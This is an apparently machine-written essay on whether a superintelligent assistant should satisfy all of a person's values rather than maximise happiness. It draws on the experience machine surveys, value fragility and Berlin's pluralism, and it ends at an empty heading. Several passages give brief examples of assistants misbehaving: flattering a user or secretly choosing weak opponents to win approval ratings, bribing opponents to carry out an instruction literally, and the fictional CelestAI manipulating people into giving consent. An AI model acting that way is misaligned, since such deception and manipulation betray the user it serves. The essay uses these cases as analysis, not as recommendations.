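# Satisfying all of a person's values: a design target for a superintelligent assistant, and the problem of values that conflict over time

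## What would it mean for an assistant to satisfy a person's values?

A superintelligent assistant is a hypothetical AI, far more capable than any human, that acts on one person's behalf. Its builders have to choose a design target, which is what they want the system to bring about. One proposal is that the assistant should satisfy all of the person's values, without reducing them to a single quantity such as happiness. This becomes difficult when those values conflict.

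Suppose a tennis player loves competition and hates losing. She has an assistant that can do anything physically possible, and she asks it to arrange her life. The assistant can easily cure her bad knee, find her a coach and free up her afternoons. But she also wants matches she could really lose, and she doesn't want to lose them. Can the assistant give her everything she cares about?

The stock phrase for the two sides of her predicament, "the thrill of victory and the agony of defeat", comes from the opening of ABC's *Wide World of Sports*, an American television programme that ran from 1961 to 1997. In a 1998 interview, the Television Academy's *Jim McKay*, the programme's host said that he and the producer Roone Arledge both thought the planned opening was bad, so they went into an engineer's room and put some words together. MPR News' *Jim McKay, 1921-2008* (2008) also credits McKay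 with "the agony of defeat". Some accounts credit the narration to the television writer Stanley Ralph Ross instead, so the authorship is a little uncertain. The phrase is a slogan for people watching sport, and it is no evidence that the thrill depends on the agony.

### Values, preferences and rewards

Here, a *value* is something a person cares about for its own sake. The tennis player values competition and her friends. She doesn't value her racket in this sense, since she would swap it for any other that played as well.

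A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another at a given time. Suppose a woman values both tennis and her friends. On Thursday she would rather practise than go to a party, and on Saturday she would rather go to the party. Her preference has changed, but she may still value both. Preferences are evidence about values, often the best an assistant has, but people have far more preferences than values, and their preferences are much less stable.

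*Reward* is the number that an AI system learns, during training, to make as large as possible, and a reward function is the rule that assigns that number. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018) counts reward functions, along with related tools such as utility functions and loss functions, among the central tools of machine learning, but notes that they run into difficulty when a system has to pursue several independent objectives that cannot be reduced to each other. A person's values may well be like that. If so, they form a *bundle of values*, several separate items with none defined by another, and it is not obvious what single number could represent them all. A high reward also guarantees nothing about the tennis player's life unless the reward function tracks what she cares about.

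*Value satisfaction* means that the world, including the person's own life, matches the person's values, whether or not the person feels pleased. The term can be confusing because "satisfied" also describes a feeling. Suppose an assistant secretly pays a player's opponent to lose the final. The player feels satisfied when she lifts the trophy, but she values winning real matches, and this wasn't one. A person's values can also be satisfied without her feeling anything. If the player's old doubles partner recovers from a serious illness and the news never reaches her, things are as she would want them to be, but she feels no pleasure from it.

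Let *w* be a complete way the world could go, let *s₁(w)*, *s₂(w)* and so on be how far *w* satisfies each of her values, and let *e(w)* be everything she experiences in *w*. The honest final and the fixed final can have exactly the same *e(w)* but different scores for real victory, so no target defined only on her experiences can distinguish them. In this notation, her question to the assistant is whether there is any *w* in which every one of these scores is as high as it could be if that value were the only one she had.

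### Three accounts of wellbeing

A natural answer is that the assistant should make her life go well. Philosophers call how well a life goes for the person living it *wellbeing*, and they disagree about what it consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes it as what is "good for" someone and treats the division into hedonist, desire and objective list theories as standard. That division goes back to an appendix in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* also calls it now-standard but argues for a more expansive one, so the three theories are better treated as starting points than as a complete list. The differences between them matter for an assistant because each theory would lead it to arrange the tennis player's life differently.

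On the hedonist account, wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a pleasure's worth depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is. An assistant built on this would estimate how much she enjoys winning, how much losing hurts and for how long, and then look for the schedule with the best balance. It could consider fixing her matches, as long as she never found out, or getting her to give up tennis for something that felt better. John Stuart Mill added a third measure, quality, by which some pleasures are inherently worth more. That might make a hard-fought match worth more than a long series of hot baths, but the match would still count only for the pleasure in it.

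A desire theory identifies wellbeing with getting what one wants. Parfit writes that what is best for someone is what would best fulfil his desires "throughout his life". An assistant that follows this theory would have no reason to bribe her opponent if she prefers a real win to a fake one, since her preference is about the match and not her impression of it. But her preferences conflict. Before any given match, she prefers winning to losing. If asked in January whether she would like the whole season's results settled in advance, she says no, and she is sincere both times. An assistant that acts on her preferences one match at a time will give her a season with settled results, which she said she didn't want.

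Objective list theories hold that certain things make a life better whatever the person thinks of them. The textbook AI Safety Book gives happiness, health, relationships and knowledge as examples, and says that part of the motivation for these theories is that some preferences seem mistaken or harmful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of positive psychology mentions the psychologist Martin Seligman's list, which also includes accomplishment. An assistant working from such a list might enter her for difficult tournaments because accomplishment is good for her, or cut her training because her friendships are suffering. Her hatred of losing would count through its effect on her happiness, if happiness is on the list, and she couldn't remove an item she didn't value. The assistant needn't force anything on her, since a list can include autonomy, but the list still wouldn't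 come from her.

Value satisfaction is closest to the desire account and easily confused with it, but it is a target for an assistant, not a claim about what is good for the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that giving money to a development charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive help, while it remains an open question whether it is good for the giver. Suppose the tennis player wants to give away half her prize money for its own sake. An assistant that aims at her wellbeing has to work out whether the gift benefits her before deciding whether to help, whereas one that aims at satisfying her values can help without answering that question. It also doesn't have to settle which of the three accounts is right, which I think counts in favour of the target, since philosophers have long disagreed about them.

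It does need some view about time, because she asked for a whole life, not just a set of matches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute over whether a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that starts well and declines, even when the total wellbeing is the same. Most athletes would care whether a championship came before or after ten years of defeats, though the results are the same either way. If she does too, the order of events is one of the things she values.

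### A fictional example

A well-known fictional illustration of this target is *Friendship is Optimal*, a 2012 story based on the children's franchise *My Little Pony*, by a writer who uses the name Iceman. Iceman announced it on the forum LessWrong as a story about an optimizer (a system that searches for whatever scores highest on its goal) written to "satisfy human values through friendship and ponies".

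In the plot, as summarised by the fan-written wiki TV Tropes, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game, and the studio's chief executive, an AI expert named Hanna, builds an AI version of the character Princess Celestia to run it. Hanna gives this AI, CelestAI, the single drive in Iceman's description. CelestAI works out how to copy human minds into the game, which destroys the original body, and persuades nearly everyone to go. It must get consent first, but the consent doesn't have to be informed, and CelestAI apparently gets one character drunk to make him easier to persuade. Each person then lives in a part of the game world that CelestAI has designed around them. By the end, CelestAI is taking apart galaxies for computing material, along with any inhabitants who don't meet its programmed definition of "human".

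The people inside don't get uninterrupted bliss. Uploaded characters can move their new bodies perfectly from the start, yet one of them, David, has to learn magic from nothing. TV Tropes says this is because he values the experience of starting from scratch. Some characters go on fighting in the game because fighting satisfies their values, and "dying" there means some pain and a trip to the hospital. An AI that maximised pleasure would have little reason to keep these difficulties, whereas an AI that satisfies values has to keep them for anyone who cares about them. The tennis player would presumably get to play her matches, but in a pony's body.

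That last condition is a flaw in the drive Hanna chose, because someone who values staying human can't have that value satisfied through ponies. It also means CelestAI's target isn't quite the one discussed here. CelestAI further departs from that target by treating satisfaction as a quantity and trying to push each person's to its theoretical maximum. The game awards points called bits, and David wonders whether the number he got for an intellectual epiphany means it made him four times as happy as sex did. The story thus assumes that insight and sex can be measured on one scale. An actual designer would have to find out whether a person's values can be measured that way.

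The story isn't evidence about what a real system would do, since its author decides how things turn out. It also doesn't settle whether the outcome would be good. According to *MLP*, an essay that touches on the franchise's fan fiction, readers split roughly evenly between seeing the story's world as a utopia and as a horrifying dystopia. That is one observer's impression, not a survey, but it suggests that people can agree on what a world of satisfied values would be like and still disagree about whether they would want it.

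Iceman has also warned against reading the story as a forecast. In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), a post for its eleventh anniversary, Iceman called it a product of its time that did not predict how things have turned out. A decade earlier, people had speculated that AI would think symbolically and try to maximise a utility function, and that someone would write a "seed" program able to improve its own source code. CelestAI is that kind of machine, and the AI systems people were using in 2023 did not resemble it. Iceman's remark is three years old and is about how the systems work. The question of which target to choose would arise for any very capable assistant, however it was built.

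### Instructions and approval

Two simpler targets are easy to mistake for value satisfaction, because in ordinary cases all three lead to the same action. One is following instructions. If the tennis player asks for a court at six, booking it follows her instruction and also serves her values. But if she says "make sure I win on Saturday", an assistant that goes by the words alone could bribe her opponent or make her opponent miss the train. It would have done what she asked, but she would have lost what she wanted from winning.

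The other is maximising approval. Much of the training of current AI systems uses human judgements of their output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the system then trains to score well on that model's predictions, so the reward is roughly predicted approval. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) observes that such methods are technically neutral between value systems, and that the preferences they learn from do not necessarily match broader ideas of a flourishing life. It also lists sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, among the faults that can remain in a system that meets a growing checklist of safety constraints. If the tennis player rates her assistant every Sunday, it will get a good rating by blaming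 Saturday's defeat on the umpire, and a better one by finding her weaker opponents without telling her.

Laukkonen and colleagues, whose affiliations include Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, propose human flourishing as a target in its own right. They include health, meaning, character and close relationships in flourishing, so it looks more like an objective list than one person's values. But they want it to be "user-authored", and they object to treating wellbeing as a single objective to maximise. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't claim a full solution, so it isn't evidence that anyone knows how to build such a system. It is more helpful on paternalism, the main worry about any target that goes beyond what people say. Following instructions is crude but keeps the person in charge. An assistant that overrides an instruction for the sake of someone's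 "real" values needs to be right about them, and it may have absorbed somebody else's idea of a good life without anyone noticing.

Their answer depends on who sets the goal. They distinguish guidance that a user has authorised, where the system helps bring the user's immediate actions into line with their own higher-order goals, from goals that someone else defines or enforces on the user's behalf. They add that some people may explicitly want a system that just follows instructions, and should be able to have one. On this view, the tennis player's words still matter a great deal to an assistant that aims to satisfy her values, both as evidence of those values and as permission to act on them. If she says "make sure I win on Saturday", the assistant should probably ask whether a fixed match would count.

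## Why not have the assistant maximise one thing, such as happiness?

The simplest way out of the tennis player's difficulty would be to have the assistant maximise a single quantity, such as her happiness, meaning the hedonist's balance of pleasure over pain. The assistant would never face a clash between two values, because it would have only one. It would also get most things right, since the things she wants, such as a mended knee, often make her happier too. Any trouble should appear in cases where increasing her happiness would not serve the other things she cares about.

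### A pill for the joy of discovery

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who founded LessWrong, describes such a case in *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. The futurist Greg Stock had argued in a talk that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real joy. Yudkowsky told him afterwards that such pills were probably possible but that he wouldn't voluntarily take them. Stock replied that they would be so much more fun that scientific work couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that they might be, and said he would therefore make sure never to take them. Stock seemed surprised by this answer, and Yudkowsky hadn't expected that reaction.

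They agreed about how the pill would feel but disagreed about whether that feeling was enough reason to take it. Yudkowsky argues that it isn't. He concedes that people tend to do things that make them happy, but a consequence of an action need not be the only reason for it, or even the main one. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post, he values being free of pain for its own sake, but he can also value it as a means to something else.

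So anyone who claims that all value comes down to happiness has a lot to prove. The claim is false if anything else matters for its own sake, even if happiness is the most important consideration in every decision. A single counterexample is enough to refute it, and Yudkowsky thinks the pill is one.

Yudkowsky also considers the opposite case, where the object exists and the feeling doesn't. He says he wouldn't value a screensaver that produces beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody ever sees them. He concludes that full value needs both a real discovery and a person who takes joy in it. The screensaver case therefore doesn't prove the hedonist right, because a feeling can be necessary without being the only thing that matters, just as a car needs petrol but also needs an engine.

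He would also be disturbed if people retreated into simulated worlds and fell in love with characters that had no minds, even if they never found out. He wouldn't enter such a world even if another pill would make him forget that he had. He cares whether people reach a happy state through their own efforts or because someone is secretly steering them. He values many things for their own sake, including art, science, love, lust, freedom and friendship, and he doesn't think any of them reduces to another.

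Strictly, the pill example shows only that one man values at least one thing besides happiness. Each further item on the list needs its own test, in which he imagines having the feeling without the thing itself and decides whether he would accept the swap. The tennis player has already made one such decision, because she wouldn't accept the fixed final. A test like this doesn't show what other people value, but an assistant that serves one person needs to know only what that person values.

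### The experience machine

The best-known case of this kind is much older and more general. In *The Experience Machine*, an excerpt from his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that could give people any experience they desired. They would think and feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. He asked whether you would plug in for life. His second version, published in 1989 and quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, removes some distractions. Friendly beings from another galaxy supply the machines, everyone else can have one too, and users forget that they plugged in. The machine also has a random device for people who like uncertainty, so the tennis player could have matches whose results she couldn't predict.

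Nozick expected people to refuse. According to *Happiness, Psychology, and Degrees of Realism*, one of his reasons was that we want to do certain things, not only have the experience of doing them. *Achievement and Enhancement* adds that he thought people want to be a certain way, which someone floating in a tank presumably isn't.

According to the argument against hedonism, if only the feel of experiences matters, life in the experience machine is at least as good as any real life, and usually better. But most people would refuse it. The best explanation of their refusal, on this argument, is that something besides how experiences feel matters to them, and the best explanation of that is that something else really is good for them. A better explanation of the refusals would therefore undo the argument.

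Philosophers long treated Nozick's experience machine as decisive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a list of twenty-eight scholars who had written that it refutes hedonism or related theories, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) still presents it as an argument against hedonism. But Nozick only presumed that people would refuse to plug in, and experimenters did not test this until decades later.

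### What people choose

*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports surveys handed out in four first-year university classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy. Each sheet described one of seven scenarios, including Nozick's 1974 version.

Felipe De Brigard had already reversed the case by asking American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all their lives. In the version quoted in the blog post *a response to experience machine* (2022), the operators apologise for connecting the wrong person and offer a choice between returning to real life and staying with the conversation erased from memory. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he told some students nothing about their lives outside the machine, others that they were in a maximum security prison in West Virginia, and others that they were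 multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

In Weijers's preferred scenario, a stranger named Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Students had to say where, for his own sake, Boris should spend the rest of his life. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and put it to people who do small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website.

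Two other studies varied the offer. Hindriks and Douven (2018), as reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replaced the machine with a pill. In Weijers's talk slides, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), one group considered an ordinary offer of a machine, and another imagined that all their family and friends had already accepted their own machines.

| Scenario | Study | People | Preferred real life |
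|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's 1974 machine | Weijers | 79 | 84% |
| Already inside, real life unknown | De Brigard | 24 | 54% |
| Already inside, really in prison | De Brigard | 24 | 13% |
| Already inside, really rich in Monaco | De Brigard | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, happier in the machine | Weijers | 77 | 45% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | Rowland | 81 | 90% |
| Short version of the machine | Hindriks and Douven | not given | 71% |
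| Pill instead of machine | Hindriks and Douven | not given | 47% |
| Machine, family and friends outside | Weijers | 140 | 58% |
| Machine, family and friends already in machines | Weijers | 101 | 32% |

(Rowland gives 82 people for Weijers's version of Boris and 54.5% for the machine. No whole number of people out of 82 gives that percentage, whereas 42 out of 77 does, and 77 is the number in Weijers's notes.)

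De Brigard's explanation is *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. People who believe they are in reality want to stay there, and many who imagine they are in a machine want to stay there too. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the large majority who refuse Nozick's machine with the 13% who would leave De Brigard's, without mentioning that leaving meant going to prison. The version with no details is a fairer comparison, and slightly more than half of the students given it chose to leave. Each group had 24 students, and the results for that version and the Monaco one differ by a single student. De Brigard also never gave his students Nozick's original, so any comparison with it mixes different samples.

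The reasons people give for refusing Nozick's machine are another problem for his argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that about a third of those who refused it in Weijers's survey seemed to reject the terms of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break. Some cited responsibilities to others, and 9% of refusers said roughly that coming out every two years, as the 1974 version requires, would be depressing. Philosophers did no better in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr 2018), which tested whether their training protects them from such errors. According to the encyclopedia, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality misread or embellished the story, against 39% of laypeople.

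Rowland's result looks like a strong reply on Nozick's behalf, but his survey didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should think. The encyclopedia calls this a severe mistake. Rowland had anticipated the point, and notes that he asked everyone to explain their choice and that only one of the 73 people who chose reality said it made no difference. That seems a reasonable defence. A harder objection is that Boris gives up no happiness by choosing reality. Anyone who gives even a slight chance to the idea that reality matters will pick the real life when happiness is equal, just as someone might take a free lottery ticket without thinking it is worth much.

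Together, the surveys don't fit either simple view very well. Most people give reality some weight, since they choose it when they lose nothing by doing so. Many will give it up for enough pleasure, or to avoid being in prison. Rowland thinks many people believe that pleasure counts for more than any other good but isn't the only good. Someone who believes this has several values, and happiness is a very important one.

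### The hedonist's reply

A hedonist can accept all these numbers and still say that people value discovery only for how it feels. On this account, scientists have enjoyed discoveries so often that they now want them even when someone offers the enjoyment separately. Silverstein argued in 2000 that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including the desire to refuse the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people who choose the less pleasant option seem to be a counterexample, and that the claim that they are following desires they aren't aware of needs proof. It does accept a milder claim, that people refuse partly to avoid the distress they feel now at the prospect of being plugged in.

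What a person wants can also differ from what first led them to want it. A child may start playing with another child because it is fun, and thirty years later fly across the world to sit by her friend's hospital bed. The friendship began with fun, but that doesn't mean fun is what she wants now. She would probably be insulted if someone offered her a pill that made her feel good instead of the visit.

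The hedonist has a better argument. Wanting something doesn't make it good for you, as with smokers who want cigarettes. Perhaps Yudkowsky wants real discoveries but would have a better life on the pill. No survey could refute this, because surveys record what people choose or judge, and the hedonist claims that people are mistaken about their own good. *AI Wellbeing* cites the philosopher Peter Railton's principle that what is good for someone must connect with what they would find at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware. This principle counts against the hedonist's argument, but *AI Wellbeing* uses it mainly against objective list theories and says only that hedonists may face similar challenges. A hedonist can also reject the principle.

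Recent work on ordinary judgements gives the hedonist some further support. In *Happiness and well-being*, Kneer and Haybron (2024) studied how people use terms such as "happy", "doing well" and "good life", and found that the use of all these terms depended far more on a person's inner state than on outer conditions. This does not show that outer conditions count for nothing. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still argues that status quo bias and aversion to risk may explain why people refuse the experience machine, and adds that users of virtual worlds such as *Second Life* find meaning there.

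Yet status quo bias only partly helps the hedonist. It could explain why people cling to reality even if they don't love reality itself, but someone who stays in a machine because her life is there isn't maximising pleasure either. Half of De Brigard's students turned down a millionaire's life in Monaco. A hedonist has to call that a mistake, and it may be one, but it could also be loyalty to the people and projects they know, whether or not these are real. Weijers's 2018 results suggest that relationships matter a lot here, since more people accepted the machine once their families had gone. But hedonists and their critics can both explain those results. People may have stayed in reality for the sake of their actual families, or they may have expected to be lonely, and so less happy, without them.

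So the experiments can't show whether hedonism is the correct theory of wellbeing, and Weijers himself concludes that his improved scenario gives no strong evidence either way. But we don't need to settle that question to choose a design target. An assistant that aims at value satisfaction has to find out what its own user cares about, using the majority's views only as a first guess. If Greg Stock, after thinking it over, really cares about nothing except how his life feels, then his bundle has one item and the assistant can give him the pill. The same assistant would keep the pill away from Yudkowsky. An assistant that maximised happiness would have to give the pill to both men, even though Yudkowsky doesn't want it.

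If the hedonist is right, this would leave Yudkowsky worse off, because his assistant would spend years helping him with hard and often disappointing research. The reason to accept that is that he chose the research knowing what the pill would do.

It is harder to know what an assistant should do when a user is simply reluctant to change. A user who refuses a machine because she fears it will break is mistaken about the facts, and the assistant can correct her, but one who refuses because she is attached to her own life may be expressing what she values. An assistant could also easily be wrong to infer from a user's horror of Nozick's tank that she would refuse every pleasant drug. In the pill survey, slightly more than half of the people accepted a pill that changes how they feel but leaves the world around them as it is, and Stock's pill is closer to that one than to the tank.

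### Leaving out one value

One objection to maximising happiness is that it leaves out other things people care about. Arguably, even a small omission can cause great harm when the system doing the maximising is powerful enough.

Suppose the assistant divides a fixed budget *B* of time, money and effort among *n* of the tennis player's values. Let *xᵢ* be the amount it spends on value *i*, and assume that spending more on a value always satisfies that value better. The designers have correctly included every value in the assistant's score except the last, which is that her victories should be real. If *xₙ* is greater than zero, the assistant can always raise its score by moving that spending to one of the other values, so the highest-scoring plan has *xₙ* = 0. This holds however much she cares about real victories, because the score doesn't take that value into account.

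With a weak assistant, the omission of her wish for real victories might never be noticed. If the easiest way for it to get her more wins is to find her a better coach, she gets real victories as a side effect. But once the assistant can bribe any opponent without being caught, and bribery is easier than coaching, she gets wins that aren't real victories. The omission does more harm if her other values depend on the missing one. She may be proud of her trophies and want her friends' respect for winning them, but if every match is fixed, her pride is misplaced and her friends respect her for something she didn't do.

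This worry is called *value fragility*. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines it as the claim that if two agents have slightly different values, a future optimised very intensely for one will be quite low in value for the other. He is mainly interested in AIs that might seize power, but the definition also covers an assistant with an incomplete list of values. He attributes a stronger version to Yudkowsky, in which getting human values even slightly wrong might lose all the value in the future.

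Carlsmith takes the claim seriously but doubts how widely it holds, and would like a more rigorous account of when it does. He also worries about the standard example, an AI that wants only paperclips, because the difference between that goal and human values is not slight. He finds it much less clear how hard an AI would have to optimise before its behaviour went badly wrong if it tried to be helpful, harmless and honest but had slightly odd ideas of what those words meant. He is also not certain that very capable systems will optimise that hard, and some researchers are looking for ways to design systems that don't.

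Carlsmith also notes that an agent might get 99% of what it wants from a very small amount of resources. This matters for the budget argument, which depends on the assumption that more resources always help. If the tennis player's health and friendships cannot be improved further, the assistant has no reason to divert effort from real victories to them. It also has no reason to provide real victories, so she may or may not get them.

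Even the weaker claim is a serious objection to maximising happiness, which leaves out nearly everything on Yudkowsky's list. It is also a problem for an assistant that works from a bundle of values, because somebody has to write or learn the list, and a list that leaves out one value in twenty can fail in the same way as a list of one. The tennis player may not think to mention that she wants her wins to be real until an assistant offers to fix a match. An assistant is therefore safer if it treats its list as unfinished and checks with her before doing something drastic than if it assumes the list is complete and maximises it.

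### One score and one value

None of this rules out representing a person's many values with a single number. Decathlon scoring combines the results of ten events into one total, but the decathlon is still ten events, and decathletes train for those events rather than for points as a separate goal.

Suppose the tennis player is choosing between a real tournament, a party with her friends and a tournament that the assistant has fixed for her. She ranks them in that order, so we can score them 3, 2 and 1. An assistant that picks the option with the highest score will enter her for the real tournament, and that choice reflects how she values competition, friendship and honesty. Scores of 90, 12 and 5 would have led to the same choice. For any finite set of options, as long as her ranking covers every pair and has no cycles, the assistant can score each option by counting how many others it beats.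 The score is only a record of how she ranks things she values, and isn't itself one of them.

An assistant can maximise a single score for how well it satisfies a person's values without reducing those values to one thing. If she values fair play, fixing a match to make her smile lowers the score. Happiness is a poor target because it leaves out other things she values, not because it is a number, and a design that avoids numbers can still leave out something that matters. How to calculate the score when her ranking of values has gaps, or when her values conflict strongly, is a separate problem.

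Having only one value also doesn't guarantee a single score. *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* points out that different kinds of happiness might be measured on different scales, or might not convert into each other at all. Someone who cared only about pleasure might be unable to tell whether a hot bath gives her more of it than a hard-fought match. An assistant that served only her happiness would then face the same sort of choice that the single target was supposed to remove.

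Ranking the options by score also doesn't remove a conflict, because the highest-scoring option may still leave her without something she wanted. In the example, that option is a tournament she might lose.

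## Which conflicts between values would remain however capable the assistant is?

Two values conflict when no available option satisfies both as fully as each could be satisfied alone. A more capable assistant has more options, so we might hope that conflicts would disappear as assistants improve. To find out which ones would, we can ask whether more resources, skill or knowledge would remove each conflict.

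A more capable assistant can bring about a wider range of futures. Suppose it could bring about any logically possible future, and the person's values stayed the same. Any conflict between those values that still existed would remain however capable the assistant became.

Adding to *A* can also create conflicts. A junior tennis player who can't afford to travel has no conflict between touring the world and having lunch with her grandmother every Sunday. Once an assistant finds her a sponsor, she has to choose between them, though she is no worse off, since she can still stay at home. So we can't judge an assistant by how few conflicts its user has.

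### Five kinds of conflict

Many everyday conflicts come from scarcity of time, money or ability. Suppose a father wants to learn Italian and coach his daughter's football team. Each takes four hours a week, and he has four hours free. If an assistant frees another four by doing his shopping, cooking and tax return, he can do both, because the two activities compete only for his time. Capability reduces scarcity, but a real assistant might never end it. The daughter will be nine for only one year, and if her father wants to do two hundred things with her that year, he will have to leave some out.

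Other conflicts occur at a single moment. On Sunday morning the same man wants to walk on the beach alone and also with his brother. No amount of money will let him do both at once. Even if the assistant could make a copy of him, each of the two men would get only one of the walks. He could walk alone on Saturday and with his brother on Sunday, which may be all he wants, though taking turns has its own difficulties.

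Some values, called *whole-life values*, depend on the pattern of a person's entire life, and when two of them conflict, taking turns doesn't help. Suppose a woman from a fishing village wants to live there for good, knowing every family, and be buried beside her parents. She also wants to be a person who never stays anywhere long. If she alternates between ten years in the village and ten years on the road, she satisfies neither value, because neither can be satisfied a few years at a time. Living longer wouldn't help either, since even if the assistant keeps her healthy for a thousand years, she won't have settled for good if she moves away in the last of them.

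In cases of dependence, something good requires the possibility of something bad. Suppose a man is about to ask his girlfriend to marry him. He wants her to say yes because she chooses to, but he would also like it to be impossible for her to say no. The assistant can help him become a better partner, warn him that it is too soon, or spare him the suspense if it can predict her answer. But if it drugs her so that she can't refuse, she is no longer choosing to say yes, which is what he wanted. She only needs to be able to refuse, and if she accepts, he never suffers a refusal. Contests are the main case of dependence, and they are harder because anyone who plays enough real matches will probably lose some.

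The last kind of conflict is over rank. Suppose two sisters play the violin, and each wants to be the best violinist in their town. If each has a superintelligent assistant, both may come to play better than anyone alive today, but they can't both be the best. Their assistants could found a second orchestra so that each sister leads one, which would help if what they wanted was to lead an orchestra. An assistant that serves only the elder sister faces a conflict between values only if she loves her sister and wants her to succeed too.

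One situation can contain several kinds of conflict. The tennis player who loves competition and hates losing is short of free afternoons (scarcity), wants matches that she could lose (dependence) and wants a title that only one player can hold (rank). The assistant can free up her afternoons, but that won't help with the other two conflicts.

### Berlin's claim that some goods cannot be combined

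Isaiah Berlin (1909–97), a British philosopher and historian of ideas, argued that some conflicts between genuine goods would remain even in an ideal world. In a 1988 address printed in The New York Review of Books, he recalled that he had once believed the opposite. The great philosophers he read as a student seemed to agree that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers are compatible. Berlin called this view *monism*.

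Reading Machiavelli changed Isaiah Berlin's mind about values. Machiavelli wanted a state like the Roman Republic, which needed brave, proud citizens and rulers who knew how to seize power. He observed that Christian humility and acceptance of suffering would not produce such people. He didn't condemn the Christian virtues, but he thought nobody could combine them with the Roman ones. Berlin was shocked to realise that supreme values need not be compatible. His own view, *value pluralism*, is that there are many genuine values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* summarises him as holding that these values can clash without anyone having misunderstood them.

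Berlin thought that a perfect whole, in which all good things coexist, was incoherent as well as unattainable. He called it a conceptual truth that "some among the Great Goods cannot live together." He was mainly concerned with politics and with the millions of people killed for the sake of supposedly perfect societies. But he also said that values may easily clash within a single individual, which is the conflict an assistant with one user has to deal with.

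Some of Berlin's examples are weaker than others. He mentions an artist whose devotion to a masterpiece plunges his family into misery and squalor. An assistant could end the squalor by paying the rent, although the family might still miss the artist. In a short credo from 1994, quoted by Persuasion, Berlin says that knowledge cannot be fully reconciled with happiness, because learning that he had an incurable disease would not make him happier, but a capable enough assistant might cure the disease. He also sets spontaneity against careful planning. An assistant could do the planning and leave its user free to be spontaneous, though the conflict would remain if she wanted to plan things herself.

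Justice and mercy are a better example. If strict justice means giving an offender the whole sentence he deserves, and mercy means giving him less, then no sentence can be both strictly just and merciful, however wise the judge is. The same credo mentions a choice "between peace and excitement", and probably no one can be fully at peace and thrilled at the same moment.

Separating these examples matters because Berlin defended pluralism in two ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he based it on ordinary experience, in which people have to sacrifice one ultimate end for another, but he also held that it was a necessary truth. Experience can't show that a conflict is necessary, since nobody has experience of a superintelligent assistant. We have to check, for each pair of values, whether one excludes the other by its nature.

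A monist can reply that when two values seem to exclude each other, we have described at least one of them badly. Perhaps justice, properly understood, already takes account of everything that calls for mercy, so the right punishment satisfies both. Berlin answers that people who harmonise values in this way are using the same names for different things, and that if "justice" in a perfect world never conflicts with mercy, it isn't the justice we care about.

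The monist's reply works in some small cases. The man on the beach may say he wants solitude when he only wants not to talk. If his brother is happy to walk in silence, there was never any conflict. But suppose the assistant tells the woman from the fishing village that what she really values is a sense of home, and that it can give her one wherever she goes. If she is relieved and says this is what she meant all along, the assistant has described her value better than she had. If she says no, she wants to grow old in that village, the assistant has replaced her value with one that is easier to satisfy. A persuasive assistant could talk her into agreeing, so her answer isn't a perfect test of the new description, but it is better evidence than the description's neatness.

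Pluralism also affects how easily an AI could learn someone's values. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz points out that facts about the world support each other. If New York is east of San Francisco, then San Francisco is west of New York, so a language model can in principle use inference to fill gaps and correct mistakes in its training data. If pluralists are right, truths about values don't necessarily support each other in this way, so a model can infer less from the ones it knows. An assistant may know that its user values both truthfulness and kindness and still be unable to work out what she would want to tell a friend who has written a bad novel. Queloz concludes only that such gaps would be significantly harder to fill, and that people would have to decide more for themselves.

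### Which values pull against each other

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz studied conflicts between values with questionnaires. In a study published in 1992, people from 20 countries, mostly schoolteachers and university students, rated 56 values, such as "an exciting life" and "social order", as guiding principles in their own lives. The scale ran from −1, for a value they opposed, to 7, for one of supreme importance. Schwartz then used a statistical method to plot the values as points on a map, where two values are close together if people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly too.

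The points formed a rough circle, which Schwartz divided into ten broad values. Self-direction and stimulation lay opposite security, conformity and tradition. Power and achievement lay opposite benevolence (concern for people close to you) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature). Hedonism fell between stimulation and achievement. Later studies in many more countries found broadly the same circle, with local differences.

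Schwartz's explanation is that acting on one value tends to get in the way of acting on the values opposite it. Someone who constantly seeks novelty will find it hard to keep her life secure. But the map records which values the same people rate highly, so we can't tell from it whether anyone could satisfy two opposite values together. Scarcity could produce part of the pattern, since few people have time both to get rich and to look after their neighbours. An assistant could still use the map as a first guess about where a new user's values will conflict. If she rates an exciting life and security equally highly, the assistant should ask her about that early.

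### When neither option is better

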